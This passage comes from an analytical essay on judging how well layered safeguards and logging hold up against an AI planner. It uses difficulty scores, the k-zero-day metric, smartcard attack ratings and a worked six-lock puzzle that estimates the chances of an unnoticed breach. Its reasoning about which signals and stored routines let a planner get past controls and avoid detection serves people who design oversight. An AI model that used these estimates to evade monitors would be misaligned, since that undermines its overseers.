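|---|---|
| Ten steps at 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Nine steps at 3.0 and one at 7.0 | 7.1 |
| The same, but the planner knows the nine easy steps | 7.0 |
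| The same, but the planner knows the hard step | 5.2 |

Learning nine of the ten steps barely helps this planner, while learning the hardest one removes almost two points. So a reviewer should first look for the hardest step the planner doesn't already know.

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step exercise with a total score of 5.4, including 0.84 from an orchestration rating of 4.2. The two hardest steps score 3.4 and 3.0 and together make up about half of the ten steps' combined difficulty (author's arithmetic). Another step scores 0.8. Length does have some effect on this scale, since every step is easy by Irregular's definition (below 4) but the whole exercise is medium (4.0 to 6.9).

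The total also stays the same when the size of the steps changes, as long as the scorers adjust the scores. If they split a step scored 3.0 into four equally difficult parts, each part should score about 1.75, and the four scores combine to 3.0. If they gave each part 3.0 instead, the total would rise to 4.3 (author's arithmetic).

Adding difficulties makes sense only if an attacker can finish one step before starting the next. In the six-lock puzzle, the planner can do this if it can tell when each lock opens, and it then needs at most 60,000 attempts. If only the sixth lock gives a signal, the difficulties multiply, and a SOLVE+ total would greatly understate how much searching is needed (author's inference).

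The scores also depend on expert judgement, which Irregular tries to make more consistent with written scoring tables and peer review. The scores measure difficulty for people, because difficulty for models is a less established concept. A step that takes a person a week may be routine for a model, and the total wouldn't reflect that. In an earlier notice, Irregular warns that the single total may be misleading and recommends looking at the separate skills.

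There is some evidence that such judgements track real difficulty. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE*, which describes the scale that SOLVE+ extends, compares SOLVE scores with the results of 16 problems from a 2023 hacking competition. The scores explained 83 per cent of the variation in how many teams solved each problem and 72 per cent of the variation in how quickly the first team did so, both on logarithmic scales. That is a good fit, but it was measured on short problems and human teams. Irregular also says that scorers can't rate a problem that depends on a flaw they don't know about.

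### Counting unknown flaws

Network security researchers have a measure for that situation. A zero-day flaw is one that the defenders don't know about, so they have no fix for it. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2013) assume that any service an attacker can reach over the network might have such a flaw, and count how many different ones the attacker would need, rather than estimate how likely the flaws are. Some earlier researchers measured security by the length of the shortest attack path, which is another form of the step-count claim. Wang and colleagues object that such measures generally ignore how severe or how likely each flaw is.

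For something worth protecting, $a$, the measure is

$$k(a) = \min_{q} \; \max\{\,|F| : F \subseteq q, \text{ with no two members of } F \text{ equivalent}\,\}.$$

Here $q$ ranges over every sequence of attacks that reaches $a$, and only attacks that use unknown flaws count. Two attacks are equivalent if they use the same flaw, so using one flaw five times counts once. They are also equivalent if the first attack effectively gains what the second would, because nothing isolates the service from the rest of its machine. The minimum selects the route that needs the fewest different flaws, which may not be the shortest route.

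In Wang and colleagues' opening example, two machines run the same remote-login program. With the default configuration, one unknown flaw in that program lets an attacker through both machines, so $k = 1$. If the administrator restricts who may connect to the program on the first machine, every route needs two different flaws, so $k = 2$. A scan for known flaws would rate both configurations as equally secure.

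In a slightly larger network, $k$ and the number of steps can differ widely (author's example). An outer gateway, an application server and a records server are arranged in a row, and each takes four primitive steps to pass. All three use the same login program, so an attacker who has one unknown flaw in that program can use it to get through each layer in turn.

| Network | Primitive steps on the easiest route | $k$ |
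|---|---|---|
| Three layers, one login program | 12 | 1 |
| Four layers, one login program | 16 | 1 |
| Three layers, a different program on the middle one | 12 | 2 |
| Three layers, three different programs | 12 | 3 |
| The same, plus a copy of the records on a backup server that runs the gateway's program and is open to the gateway | 8 | 1 |

The fourth layer in the second row makes the route longer but requires no new flaw. The backup server in the last row cancels all the benefit of the three different programs. Wang and colleagues found something similar in a case study that tried a backup server in three places. One place raised $k$ by one, another lowered it by one, and the third made no difference.

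Finding $k$ exactly is NP-hard, but checking that an attacker needs at least some small fixed number of flaws takes only polynomial time. In practice, someone must first map every possible attack on the network. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues criticise the measure in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* for assuming that such a map exists.

The measure also treats all unknown flaws as equally hard to find. Wang and colleagues point out that the Stuxnet worm used four zero-day flaws, so even $k = 4$ doesn't rule out a determined attacker. They suggest requiring a larger $k$ when more unknown flaws are available. If an AI system can find flaws quickly, that would be a reason to require a larger $k$ (author's inference).

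Where known flaws are enough, $k$ is zero and can't distinguish between networks. All 40 networks in the Incalmo tests contained only known flaws, so each has $k = 0$, although their routes took from 5 to 104 tasks (author's application). Difficulty scores could still rank them. In the six-lock puzzle, $k$ corresponds to the number of distinct codes that nobody has learned yet, which is one for identical locks, six for unrelated locks, and zero for locks that still have their published factory codes.

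### A procedure for the six locks

Neither measure fully accounts for a planner's library, because a method that is new to one planner may be routine for another. Smartcard testing offers a way to handle this. In *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, evaluators rate an attack twice, giving points for what it takes to discover the attack and further points for what a different attacker needs to repeat it from a script. The points cover time, expertise, knowledge of the device, access to it and equipment, and they apply to the whole route rather than to each step.

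Suppose an expert needs more than a month, some restricted information and specialised equipment to discover an attack (15 points), and a competent person with similar equipment can repeat it within a day (9 points). The total of 24 earns the card a rating of "enhanced-basic". If the first attack reveals a master key that all the cards share, repeating it earns no points and the total falls to 15, which is too low for any rating (author's arithmetic from the draft's tables). A working group at GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, notes in slides comparing two of these scales that multi-part attacks are "not really considered".

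A reviewer can borrow the double estimate by calculating everything once for a planner with a weak library and once for a planner with a strong one. To show how, the puzzle needs some detail. Suppose locks 1, 2 and 4 are a common model that still has its factory code. Locks 3 and 5 are a second model, whose code is the serial number read backwards. Lock 6 has a random code that the owner chose. (The procedure, the example and all the figures in it are the author's.)

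1. **List the layers and the easiest known route through them.** There are six locks and 24 primitive steps. The reviewer should also look for ways around a lock.
2. **Group the layers that yield to the same method.** The six locks need only three methods: the factory code, the serial-number rule and the random code.
3. **Estimate how familiar each method is to this planner.** Suppose that on practice locks the planner uses the factory code nine times in ten and the serial-number rule one time in twenty, and never enters the random code in 1,000 attempts. Its chance of entering that code could still be 0.3 per cent. By the policy-guided search bound, a planner with those probabilities would need to examine at most about 1.1 million positions.
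4. **Compute the decision count for a weak and a strong library.** The weak library holds only what the planner has reliably shown, which is the factory code. It needs three decisions for those locks and twelve for the other three, or 15 in all. The strong library holds everything that the planner could plausibly have learned, saved or received from someone, including a leaked code for lock 6. It needs six.
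5. **Report the range beside the chances of failure and detection.** The table assumes that a single action works 95 per cent of the time and a stored routine 99.9 per cent, that each log entry has a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone, and that all of these are independent.

| | Weak library | Strong library |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive steps | 24 | 24 |
| Decision count | 15 | 6 |
| Within a depth limit of eight? | no | yes |
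| Sequences to examine if only the sixth lock gives a signal | $4.2 \times 10^{15}$ | $4.8 \times 10^6$ |
| Attempts if the planner can tell when each lock opens | about 30,000 | at most 18 |
| Chance of carrying out the route without an error | 54% | 99% |
| Chance of detection if the log records every primitive step | 71% | 71% |
| Chance of detection if the log records only the planner's choices | 54% | 26% |
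| Chance of completing the route unnoticed in one attempt | 16 to 25% | 29 to 73% |

The depth limit of eight lies between the two decision counts, so the reviewer can't tell whether it protects the locks without knowing more about the planner. Based on the table, a planner that has the first two methods but not the random code needs nine decisions, one more than the limit. The limit therefore protects the locks only while the code for lock 6 stays secret, and the reviewer should next ask who knows it.

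Even with the weak library, the depth limit doesn't stop a planner that can tell when each lock opens, since it can work on one lock at a time.

The last row is for a planner that has already found the route. For the strong library, recording every primitive step lowers the chance of an unnoticed success from 73 to 29 per cent. These percentages depend on the steps being independent, so a harmless rehearsal of the whole route would be better evidence.

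### What each design choice adds

A designer who isn't satisfied with the estimate can change the safeguards or restrict the planner. Both options have drawbacks, and people often overlook how they hinder ordinary work.

| Choice | What it adds in the puzzle | Main cost | Effect on legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another lock of a known kind | 4 steps and 1 decision, but no new method | one more lock to buy | small, but everyone has to pass it |
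| Another lock of a new kind | 4 steps, and a method to learn | another product to maintain | moderate, as staff have to learn it |
| One much harder lock | far more attempts at a single point | design work, and one secret to guard closely | falls on those who have to pass it |
| No sign that a lock has opened | search costs multiply instead of adding | faults are harder to trace | moderate, as honest mistakes are harder to fix |
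| A limit on total search | a cap on every search, whatever the route | a less capable planner | large |
| A limit on stored subroutines | up to 24 decisions instead of 6 | someone has to review the library | large, unless the limit is narrow |

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for layers of different kinds and layers of the same kind. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten all fail together once in ten billion cases if they are independent. If they always fail in the same cases, they all fail one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection. With five safeguards of one kind and five of another, where each kind fails as a block, all ten fail one time in a hundred (author's arithmetic). The paper is about methods for training safe AI systems, but the arithmetic applies equally to locks. Dung and Mai conclude that it is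 often better to work on a safeguard with unusual weaknesses than on a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest.

Variety helps only if the attacker has to deal with all of it. In one of Wang and colleagues' case studies, three web servers stand side by side in front of the target machine. Running different software on each server doesn't raise $k$, because an attacker needs to get through only one. It may even let the attacker look for a flaw in any of three programs instead of one (author's inference).

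Making one lock harder to open can add much more protection than adding another lock. The route has 28 steps whether the designer gives the sixth lock a code of eight actions or adds a seventh lock with a code of four. But when the planner can tell that a lock has opened, the seventh lock raises the maximum number of attempts from 60,000 to 70,000, while the longer code raises it to about 100 million, just over the search budget of $10^8$ (author's arithmetic). The added protection from the longer code depends on keeping that code secret. If it leaks, the other five locks take at most 50,000 attempts.

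*The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) illustrates the value of withholding confirmation with a safe that has ten dials, each with a hundred settings. A thief trying settings at random would need about $5 \times 10^{19}$ attempts on average, but only 500 if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting. Designers of safeguards often provide this kind of confirmation on purpose, because an error message that names the layer at fault helps honest users correct a mistake. One compromise is to show the user a general refusal and put the details in a log that only support staff can read (author's suggestion). This does nothing against a planner that already knows the codes, and Simon names previous experience as the other thing that shortens a search.

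Limiting the planner harms its ordinary work more than the other options do, because that work uses the same search and routines. Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, and they warn that a high safety tax tempts developers to go without the protection. A limit on total search applies even to routes nobody has thought of, though not to searches done before the limit took effect.

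A limit on stored subroutines affects the decision count most directly, but it also removes reliable, tested routines. A narrower rule would keep more of them by letting the system save routines for its work but requiring a person to approve any routine that involves a safeguard (author's suggestion). Neither rule applies to what a model has learned in training.

### Reasons to keep the step count

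The step count still belongs in the reviewer's table. Two reviewers who agree on the unit should get the same count, which can't be guaranteed for expert scores or estimates of familiarity. If the log records every step, the count also determines how many chances there are to notice the system. When two routes need the same methods, the longer one is usually harder to complete. Shojaee and colleagues found this within a single puzzle, and SOLVE+ allows for it in its total.

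The step count is also useful alongside the decision count. In the strong column, 24 steps and six decisions mean that each choice sets off four actions on average. When the ratio of steps to decisions is high, a log of the planner's choices would miss most of what the system does. A person who approves each choice would also be approving several actions at a time, so a review of single decisions needs to look inside the routines (author's inference).

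A reviewer should report the step count with its unit and the date of the search for shorter routes, instead of subtracting a depth limit from the count. For example, the reviewer could write "24 single actions on the easiest route known in October 2026".
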